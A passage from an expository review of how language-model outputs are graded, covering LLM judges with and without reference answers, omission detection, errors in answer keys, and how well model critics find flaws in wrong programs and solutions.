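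Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its intact copy, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of a judge scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. In practice, a judge has no intact copy to compare a note with. The best version that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. Telling the judges to check for completeness and answer yes or no raised the catch rate to about 40%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 32%.

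Breaking the task into parts worked better. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, it caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A cheaper version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Neither could reliably detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it elsewhere. Most of the ordinary judges ran without extended reasoning, and a Gemini judge caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so the exact rates depend on the model and its settings.

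This weakness may be specific to machines. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each.

On many-answer tasks, graders also have to agree on which omissions matter. Two strong models graded the importance of missing medical details without guidance, and their agreement was only κ = 0.18. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric. On contested tasks, people may disagree about what an answer has to mention, such as whether advice about reading a fifteen-year-old's messages must address privacy.

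### Grading claim by claim

Splitting an answer into separate claims is a popular way to make a grader more careful. It helps the grader catch false claims, but splitting only the answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of using a reference. A judge could split the answer into claims and look for each in the reference, split the reference into claims and look for each in the answer, do both, or grade the whole answer with a short rubric. For 200 ambiguous questions from the ASQA dataset, Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the answers in each reference. The judges were supposed to label these "partially supported".

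| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Grade the whole answer | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Split the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Each percentage is the share of incomplete answers that a judge recognised as incomplete. Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than grading the whole answer. Splitting both used over 70% more and did worse.

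For common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer did at least as well as grading it whole. With Gemini Flash Lite as the judge, overall accuracy was 96.3% with splitting and 93.0% without. The answer states the false claim, and splitting isolates it.

Splitting the reference can also make a judge too strict. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were originally labelled incomplete. For one question about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, the reference gave the dates of both passage and ratification, but Zhang accepted the ratification date alone. By these looser labels, splitting the answer did best with all three judges and splitting the reference did worst, though the differences were only a few answers. When models wrote new answers to 50 of the questions, judges that split the reference called most of the full answers incomplete.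 The best method depends on whether an answer must cover everything in the reference or only avoid errors.

Overall grades from people can also hide errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares accuracy ratings for whole medical responses with verdicts on their individual sections. Most responses with the highest possible rating had at least one section with an error, and the correlation between the overall rating and the share of faulty sections was only −0.39.

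Counting claims has the opposite weakness, because it gives trivial and vital claims the same weight. A drug leaflet that makes 20 claims and gets only the maximum dose wrong is still 95% correct by this count. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) therefore measures errors in vital claims separately. When the researchers put wrong key information into responses, this measure found a vital error in 75% of responses to open-ended questions and almost 90% of those to single-answer questions.

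### Flawed questions and changed inputs

Comparing an answer with a reference answer can't help if the question has no right answer and nobody has noticed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites Epoch AI's review of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In May 2026, an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 Pro's score from December 2025 predates these corrections. A critic allowed to challenge the question, as in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, can catch such flaws before they affect a score.

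An answer key can be used to grade replies to flawed questions when the test makers planted the flaws themselves, because they know that the right response is to reject the question. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) paired 30 solvable mechanics problems with versions made physically impossible by changing a value or an assumption. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In a later test of four models, Yang and Wang offered "flawed" as a reply and asked for an explanation of the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

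Withholding information can reveal differences between models that an ordinary test misses. Chae and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that required two linked legal documents. With both documents, Qwen3-32B answered 86.1% correctly and GPT-4o 85.2%. Removing one document made "cannot be answered" the right choice, which GPT-4o chose 72.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54.4%. Further training on legal texts made two Qwen models more accurate with both documents but less likely to choose "cannot be answered" when one was missing.

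It also matters whether the model can calculate with the added premise. In one of Madiraju's examples, a mathematics problem gives no prices. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question instead said that Jones sold each item for $3, the model calculated $42. Across four models, adding a premise they could calculate with made them 8 to 30 points less likely to call the question unanswerable than adding an irrelevant one. Using the invented price can be reasonable, because a person may ask a model to assume one, but it would be a problem if the price came from a faulty search result.

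A grader that reads one answer at a time can't tell whether the model would answer a reworded question differently or fail on a question that nobody asked. *Humanity's First Exam* showed the first problem by testing variants. Changing the inputs can expose both problems, but only if the grader recognises the failures. Suppose half of a large set of medical notes leave out an important fact, and a search collects every note flagged by the best of Fox and colleagues' scoring judges. At its catch rate of 8.3% and false alarm rate of 6.5%, only 56% of the collected notes would have an omission, compared with 50% of notes picked at random.

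## Whether a grader needs a reference answer to see an error

A search for failures depends on a grader that can recognise them, and people disagree about whether a grader can do that without a reference answer. Some hold that a grader that can't answer a question can't reliably grade replies to it, so somebody has to supply the answer. Others object that a reference answer is only one acceptable answer, and that the grader should instead check whether a reply gets the facts right and follows the instructions.

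An accounting question shows why some people think a grader needs a reference answer. A customer leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. What expense belongs in the accounts for 2023? The rule for low-value leases spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the lease, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. A reply of $3,000, the amount paid that year, looks sensible to a grader who doesn't know the rule, but the same grader could reject it by comparing it with the reference answer.

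### Judges on questions they got wrong themselves

The lease question comes from a benchmark that Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built to test this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older conversational benchmark. Six models produced 1,200 responses, and three people labelled each one. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus among the labels, and five of the six models judged the remaining 1,036.

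The judges had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's κ between three of the judges and the human labels.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
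| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges were close to useless on questions they had got wrong. A human-written reference repaired most of the damage, and it made the small Qwen model a better judge than GPT-4o without one. (GPT-4o's κ of 0.81 on questions it got wrong, against 0.59 on those it got right, may only reflect a different mix of right and wrong responses, which affects κ.)

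The finance professionals who labelled the responses saw the same reference answers as the judges that were given one, which explains part of the agreement between them. But it doesn't explain why judges without a reference did so much worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly themselves.

A person doesn't have to write the reference, as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people verified them, and 0.46 with no reference. Checking a model's answer may therefore be enough, which would save some of the roughly one hour it took to write and verify each finance question.

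### A judge as a solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of why this happens. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and passes a reply only if the two match. They also assume that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Let c be the chance that the judge's answer is right and k the number of possible answers.

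The judge then flags a right reply whenever its own answer is wrong, so its false alarm rate is 1 − c. It passes a wrong reply only if it happens to have made the same mistake, which has a probability of (1 − c)/(k − 1). Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of right replies that a judge passes. Here it equals

½(1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

With four options and a judge that is right 60% of the time, this gives 0.73. If the judge is right 25% of the time, as it would be by guessing, this gives 0.5, the same as flagging replies by coin toss.

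The assumption about mistakes is generous, because models trained on similar text often make the same ones. If ρ is the share of wrong replies that match the judge's own answer, balanced accuracy becomes

½(1 + c − ρ),

and the judge is no better than a coin toss once ρ reaches c. Shared mistakes matter a great deal in free text. There, two unrelated wrong answers almost never coincide, so the simple model predicts that a judge will catch nearly every wrong reply and err mainly by rejecting right ones. Real judges often do the opposite. Chandak and colleagues found that strong judges without references mostly erred by passing wrong answers, and Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, report the same tendency in three languages. In some of their settings, adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and a sample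 of human labels generally supported the changes. Either the judges share the mistakes of the models they grade, or they don't really solve the questions and pass whatever sounds plausible.

Chen and colleagues tested their model by having Claude Sonnet judge answers from Claude Haiku, a smaller model. They measured how often Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong one, which equals balanced accuracy when the verdicts are yes or no. On research-level mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet could solve only 26.7% itself and scored 0.49 as a judge. On factual questions, it could solve 56.7%, which puts the ceiling on its judging score at 0.78, and it scored 0.74.

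Those scores compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Without that restriction, a judge can do well just by giving high marks to answers to easy questions, and Sonnet's score on the factual questions would have been 0.86. The predicted ceiling held in four of five tests. The exception was Haiku judging GPQA-Diamond, where there was only one answer per question, so this comparison was impossible.

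A judge's published accuracy can also be a poor guide to c. Sonnet ran out of space before answering some GPQA-Diamond questions. It scored 84% with those questions excluded and 63% with them counted as failures. A judge is most likely to run out of space on questions it can't solve, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

The model covers only single-answer questions where the judge has no rubric or other evidence. Chen and colleagues accept that some errors, such as a wrong unit or one bad step in a proof, are easier to spot than the correct answer is to find, and critics rely on this.

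### A current judge on questions about solar cells

Newer models have surpassed the judges used in most of these experiments, so it matters whether the best current judges still need a reference answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. Many of the questions ask for a figure that summarizes many studies, such as a median efficiency. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Qwen3-14B answered every question in six set-ups that differed in what it could look up, and about 20% of its 4,530 answers were right.

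| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 91.1% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 88.9% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 89.7% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 69.9% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 54.3% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

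The retrieved material barely helped Claude, because it was mostly passages, eight at most, which can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B and a smaller Qwen model both gave the top rank to the set-up in which the model answered without looking anything up, though only 4.2% of that set-up's answers were right.

In another set-up, the answering model could query the database of devices. Claude marked 46.6% of the wrong answers from this set-up as correct when it saw only the question and answer, 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it had the reference answer. Seeing the queries let Claude refute some answers without a reference answer by finding specific faults, such as an average where the question asked for a median, but it still missed about a quarter of the wrong answers.

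The comparison somewhat overstates how much knowledge the key supplies. A judge with the key also received the rule for how close a number had to be to count as correct, and the key settled some conventions, such as whether a paper's "best" cell can stack two light-absorbing layers. A judge without the key could disagree on such points without being wrong about solar cells.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) turned exams into rubrics that included the official answers, and found that small, cheap judges then gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer.

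### Showing the judge the source

Besides a reference answer, a judge may also be missing the passages that a system's reply was based on. In one case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user wanted to know how much people pay on average to build another storey onto a home. After looking up three passages, the system replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

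Even a highly skilled judge could not have caught this error from the reply alone. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained nothing about cost. A judge that sees only the reply has to grade it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, tested how much a better judge can make up for a missing source. Three judges checked 1,100 claims that were supposed to follow from a document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it.

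A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries and varied what else they gave it. Precision in the table is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

| What the judge saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 93% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
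| Summary and a correct reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Summary and the article | 84% | 31% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Summary, article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

(The 95% follows from the other published figures for that condition.) The article made the judge much more precise, mainly by stopping it from flagging correct sentences. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain in precision.

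This is probably because good summaries of the same article select different facts. Suppose an article reports that a flood killed three people and closed a railway, and the reference summary mentions only the deaths. Another summary that mentions the closure is accurate, but a judge that compares it with the reference will find no support for that claim. Kumar and colleagues think judges tend to use the reference instead of the article because matching two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, though they didn't test this explanation.

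The result comes from one judge and one set of summaries. Two repeat runs gave almost the same figures, as did a stricter way of matching the judge's complaints to the sentences people had marked. Most of the study's numerical predictions failed, but the two about reference summaries held. Kumar and colleagues had recorded those two before the relevant runs.

Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reference helped judges choose the better of two outputs on open-ended tasks. A good example can help with that choice even if it doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular sentence is true.

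In an exploratory check on single-answer questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge did better with the reference answer than with the source, a short piece of background knowledge for each question. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers, balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge has little reason to flag it. The share of invented answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the gap there was smaller, at 88% with the reference and 85% with the background knowledge.

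Kumar and colleagues also tried hiding the question from the judge. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer, which it then used as a faulty answer key. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain, but it fits Chen and colleagues' account of judging as solving.

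### Errors in answer keys

A reference answer helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were either wrong or right but supported by invalid reasoning.

Large test sets usually have lower error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic language model, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. It also reports that wrong answer keys cap the score on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions in Arabic, at about 96%. But some difficult benchmarks are much worse. Epoch AI had to revise or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

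Even a small error rate in the answer key matters once models get most questions right. Suppose 3.3% of the keys are wrong, regardless of how hard the question is, and every right answer to those questions gets marked wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, only about 5% of its answers marked wrong are actually right. If a model is right 96% of the time, about 45% of its answers marked wrong are actually right.

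Auditors often look for wrong answer keys among the questions that strong models get "wrong". *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical exam questions that applied adversarial refutation to the key instead of to a model's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 first chose its own answer and then assessed the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, examined all 136 complaints, and 125 survived. The audit covered 612 questions, mostly ones on which the leading models had disagreed or failed, so the error rate in the whole benchmark must be lower than these numbers suggest. Removing the 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but left their ranking almost unchanged.

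*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which systems translate questions into database queries. In that audit, correcting the questions and reference queries could change which method ranked higher.

The key may still be right when most models agree on a different answer. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer to 94 of the questions that none had got right, and the complaint against the key was upheld for 59 of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, however, examined 998 questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer against the key, and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Most of the rest remained uncertain. Replacing these keys by majority vote among models would therefore have introduced more errors than it removed.

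Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a better filter from a statistical method used in exam design, which relates each test taker's ability to their chance of answering each question correctly. Of the questions the filter flagged, 81% had a wrong or disputable label, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. Land traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets and questions with no single defensible answer.

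In benchmarks for agents, the instructions and reference programs can also be faulty. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found 12 defects that the makers of ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, later confirmed. Some of these defects made tasks impossible to solve. Having five models audit 50 complex tasks cost less than $15, although experts still had to review the models' findings.

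An answer key computed from data can still be wrong. Han and colleagues found 13 device records with implausibly high efficiencies, and at least seven of these records came from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Six of their 755 answers depended on the 13 records, and leaving out those six questions changed κ by at most 0.005.

### Judges that disagree with the key

A judge may ignore a reference answer that contradicts the answer it would have given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference they were given. For a question about a famous goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old,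 so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the reference changed.

| Judge | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B with extended reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 |
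| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the reference they were given. The judges were able to follow the instructions, since their accuracy hardly changed when the wrong reference was the same as their own mistaken answer. The losses were larger when the new reference named a famous person and when the question concerned a fact that never changes, presumably because the judges had firmer beliefs in those cases.

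Changing the prompt helped only partly. On SciQ, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss with unrelated references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its loss with plausible references to 17.8 points but increased its loss with unrelated references to 66.2. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on all four datasets that Lee and colleagues used, so the problem may be much smaller with newer judges.

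A judge that follows the answer key will also follow its errors. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges altered references that kept the original style but reached a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with human labels (κ) was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with no reference. The judges occasionally noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it, but a plausible wrong reference was usually worse than none. Real errors in answer keys tend to be plausible, because absurd ones are easier to notice and correct.

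When a judge overrules a faulty reference answer, it gives the right verdict on that response but makes the score harder to interpret, because nobody can tell which verdicts rest on the reference and which on the judge's own assessment. A safer method is to have the judge grade strictly by the reference and separately flag any reference that appears wrong. Someone can then check the flagged references and regrade every model the same way.

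### What the grader needs for each kind of question

There is a strong case for using a reference answer when a question has only one correct answer. A judge that can solve the question may not need one, but testing whether it can requires reference answers for at least a sample of questions. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend this test before using a judge without references. The reference answers also need checking, especially where strong models agree on a different answer. A critic can work without a reference answer if easily checked evidence can show the error, as in much of mathematics, or if the source is short enough to search.

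When a task has many acceptable answers, a judge needs the source and a statement of what is required. Judges with neither tend to be lenient. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 varied prompts, and their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, giving a judge the source accounted for all of the improvement in how many errors it found, while giving it a list of requirements did the most to reduce false alarms. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the whole source and raised slightly more false alarms.

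*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. Adding more judges therefore doesn't protect good answers that differ from a single reference.

On contested tasks, checkers disagree even about whether the answer key contains errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had marked the better of two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of these labels to be wrong. When models from two other companies reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

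Human experts can disagree just as much. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from Thailand's bar exam that three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point accepted the direction of the conclusion but considered the omission of a section of the law decisive. Three language models gave the essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points. These scores are close to the human average of 5.3, but none of the examiners gave the essay a middling mark. A reference answer could make the judges more consistent only if it specified how much that omission should count.

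## How reliable critics are

Adversarial refutation depends on critics who find real errors and adjudicators who reject false claims of error. Studies differ widely on how many errors critics miss. The best critics miss almost no errors in some studies, but more than 90% in another.

### Breaking a wrong program

The worst results come from competitive programming. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents REFUTE, a collection of 324 wrong programs from Codeforces, a programming contest website. A contest program has to give the right output for every permitted input, so one failing input refutes it.

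Suppose the problem is to fill a bag that holds 9 kg with the most valuable items, and a program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. A critic could offer it one item that weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three that each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. The program takes the heavy item, has no room for anything else and ends up with $8, although the three light items would fit and are worth $9 together.

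In REFUTE, a model reads a problem and a wrong program, then writes a script that prints an input. A checker confirms that the input obeys the problem's rules and runs both the wrong program and a correct one on it. The model succeeds if the outputs differ. The table shows how often four models succeeded without worked examples or the chance to run code.

| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Wrong programs it broke | Wrong programs it broke after seeing a correct one |
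|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

Worked examples raised o3-mini's rate to 8.9%, and being able to run code raised DeepSeek-R1's rate to 8.6%. The estimated solving rate of o3-mini was seven times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o3-mini broke less than twice as many programs.

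Sinha and colleagues estimated the solving rates from contest Elo ratings instead of counting solved problems. They used the ratings of each model and each problem to calculate the model's chance of solving that problem, then averaged over all the problems. The gap between solving and refuting would still be large even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

The models knew from the start that every program was wrong and only had to prove it. Reading a correct program barely helped, and for o3-mini the gain was about two programs out of 324. Running a correct program helped much more. In another experiment, the models wrote scripts that tried many random inputs and compared the wrong program's output with that of a simple, slow program they had also written. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 4.0% of the programs this way, and on 15.1% when the script could use the correct program for the comparison.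 Across the models, 35% of all attempts ended in an invalid counterexample, and errors in the models' own slow programs caused 86% of these failures.

Random search also let o3-mini break 6% of the programs that all its earlier attempts had failed to break, so a critic that combines several strategies would have a higher catch rate than any single one in the table.

Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose errors that were unusually hard to find, so the low success rates are for errors that simple tests had already missed. They removed 58 programs that failed within a minute when run on random inputs. Another model had written the script that generated those inputs, without seeing the programs. They also gave priority to programs that had passed all of the organisers' tests before another contestant found an input that broke them. On those, the two best models succeeded only about 4% of the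 time. If the 58 removed programs were put back and o3-mini were credited with breaking all of them, its best success rate would rise from 8.9% to about 23%.

The models' success at breaking a program showed no clear relation to the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the programmer or the number of tests the program had passed. The models date from early 2025, so their success rates are out of date.

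### What an agreement rate of 88% to 96% covers

Marro and colleagues, whose Critique-Resilient Benchmarking depends on model critics, report a seemingly opposite result. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of their eight critics, reviewed the critics' work and agreed with each of them in 88% to 96% of cases. It agreed with GPT-3.5 in 95% of cases, even though GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

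The published F1 scores suggest that these rates cover only one kind of mistake. F1 combines precision P, the share of alleged errors that are real, with the catch rate C:

F1 = 2PC / (P + C).

If a reviewer looks only at answers to which a critic objected, the critic can't have missed any errors among them, so C is 1 and F1 becomes 2P/(1 + P). For GPT-3.5, P is 0.953, which gives the published score of 0.976. The other seven scores fit the formula to within about 0.001. If the review had included the many sound answers that critics accepted, agreement on those would have raised the agreement rate but not F1, and the formula wouldn't fit.

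The rates therefore almost certainly mean that GPT-5.4 judged 4% to 12% of the critics' objections to be unfounded. That is a good result for the critics' honesty, but the rates don't measure how many errors the critics missed.

A second check by Marro and colleagues gives better evidence of errors that critics missed. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted. If two such answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and its critic missed the error. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.2%) were contradictory. Among the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4% for any pair of models. GPT-5.4 found nine contradictions in 62 pairs when it compared GPT-3.5's unrefuted answers with those of each of five better models. The same nine GPT-3.5 answers were probably involved each time, which would mean that about 15% of its unrefuted answers were wrong. The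 true share may be higher, because two compatible answers can share a mistake or reach the same result through a faulty step.

Critics still seem to have caught far more errors in the mathematics test in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking than in REFUTE, and the two tests differ in ways that would explain this. Critics in the mathematics test can object in words, and an objection such as "this is not the trace norm" succeeds once somebody looks up the definition, whereas critics in REFUTE have to construct an input that makes a program fail. Also, most of the errors in the mathematics test came from the four weaker models, which answered 16% to 45% of the questions correctly, while the errors in REFUTE had survived a median of 17 tests.

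### Calling a solution flawed and naming the flaw

Asking models for a verdict and for the error in separate tasks can show how much the form of the question matters. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains correct and flawed solutions in fields including medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. Experts' notes explain what is wrong with the flawed solutions. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues asked models to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and, as a separate task, to identify the error in each flawed one. Another model then judged whether the named error matched the experts' description.

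The verdict scores in the table are F1 scores with correct solutions as the positive class. A grader that passed every solution would still score well above zero, so the third column gives that grader's score for comparison.

| Material | Best model's verdict score | Score for passing everything | Errors the best model named | Errors human experts named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.67 | | |
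| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% | 85% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.67 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.55 | 87% | 87% |
| University mathematics and science | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87% | |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% | |

The first row is the most useful comparison with REFUTE because it also concerns wrong programs. GPT-4 had planted subtle bugs in correct programs for 650 problems, and Recchia and colleagues kept 325 whose bug GPT-4 then failed to notice. The best model in the 2026 tests, o3, told these programs from correct ones almost perfectly. Models' measured ability to refute programs therefore ranges from 98% when they judge whether a program contains a planted bug to 9% when they must find a failing input for a bug that a human contestant overlooked. Part of the difference also comes from the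 models, since o3 was newer than o3-mini.

Models can rank differently on judging whether a solution is flawed and on identifying the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse at the second. A model may detect that a solution is wrong, or guess it from a strange final answer, without finding the faulty step.

Faulty reasoning is much harder to detect when the final answer doesn't look strange. Recchia and colleagues also collected explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these, and individual human experts in only 26%. Experts don't agree well about such cases, so the standard used to judge the critiques may explain part of the failure. Still, these low rates are consistent with how often graders pass a right conclusion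 that rests on invalid steps.

To refute an answer, a critic's ability to name the error matters more than its ability to reach a verdict. Under the rules of Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a wrong answer wins if the critic misdiagnoses the error, for instance by calling a proof circular when its real fault is that it leaves out a case. A critic that makes several allegations wins if one of them identifies a real and material error, which encourages critics to list everything they suspect. Marro and colleagues reserved the right to reject critiques with too many allegations, but say they never needed to.

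Seeing a correct solution helps a critic find the error, but only modestly. When o3 saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, each labelled, it identified the experts' first error in 79% of the graduate-level science questions and 91% of the university mathematics and science questions. Without the correct solution, the best models did so in 69% and 87%. Some of the remaining misses must come from disagreement about which step goes wrong first.

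A critic that misses some flaws can still be useful. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model.

### Training models to disprove

Models may be poor at finding counterexamples partly because they have had little training in it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, point out that work on mathematical AI has focused on proving true statements, and that the only dataset made for counterexamples had 1,216 problems. They produced about 575,000 more by taking proved theorems and deleting an assumption from each.

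For example, every whole number that is even and divisible by 3 is divisible by 6. If one deletes "even", the statement becomes false, and 9 is a counterexample. In general, a theorem of this kind has the form

∀x: H₁(x) ∧ H₂(x) ⇒ C(x).

Without the assumption H₁, a counterexample is any x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false. Such an x must also violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it.

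Li and colleagues use this last fact to give partial credit during training. In the example, 5 isn't a counterexample because it isn't divisible by 3, but it is odd, so it meets one of the conditions. A model that proposes 5 gets some credit, and a model that proposes 4 gets none. Without partial credit, a model that fails on every hard problem gets no signal about which of its attempts came closer, so it learns only from the easy ones.

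The model has to supply both a counterexample and a proof that it works, and the proof checker Lean tests the proof. This rules out false alarms as long as the formal statement matches the intended one. It also makes the test stricter, because a model fails if it finds a valid counterexample but can't write the formal proof. Some of the 575,000 problems have no solution, because a theorem may still hold without the deleted assumption even though its original proof used it.

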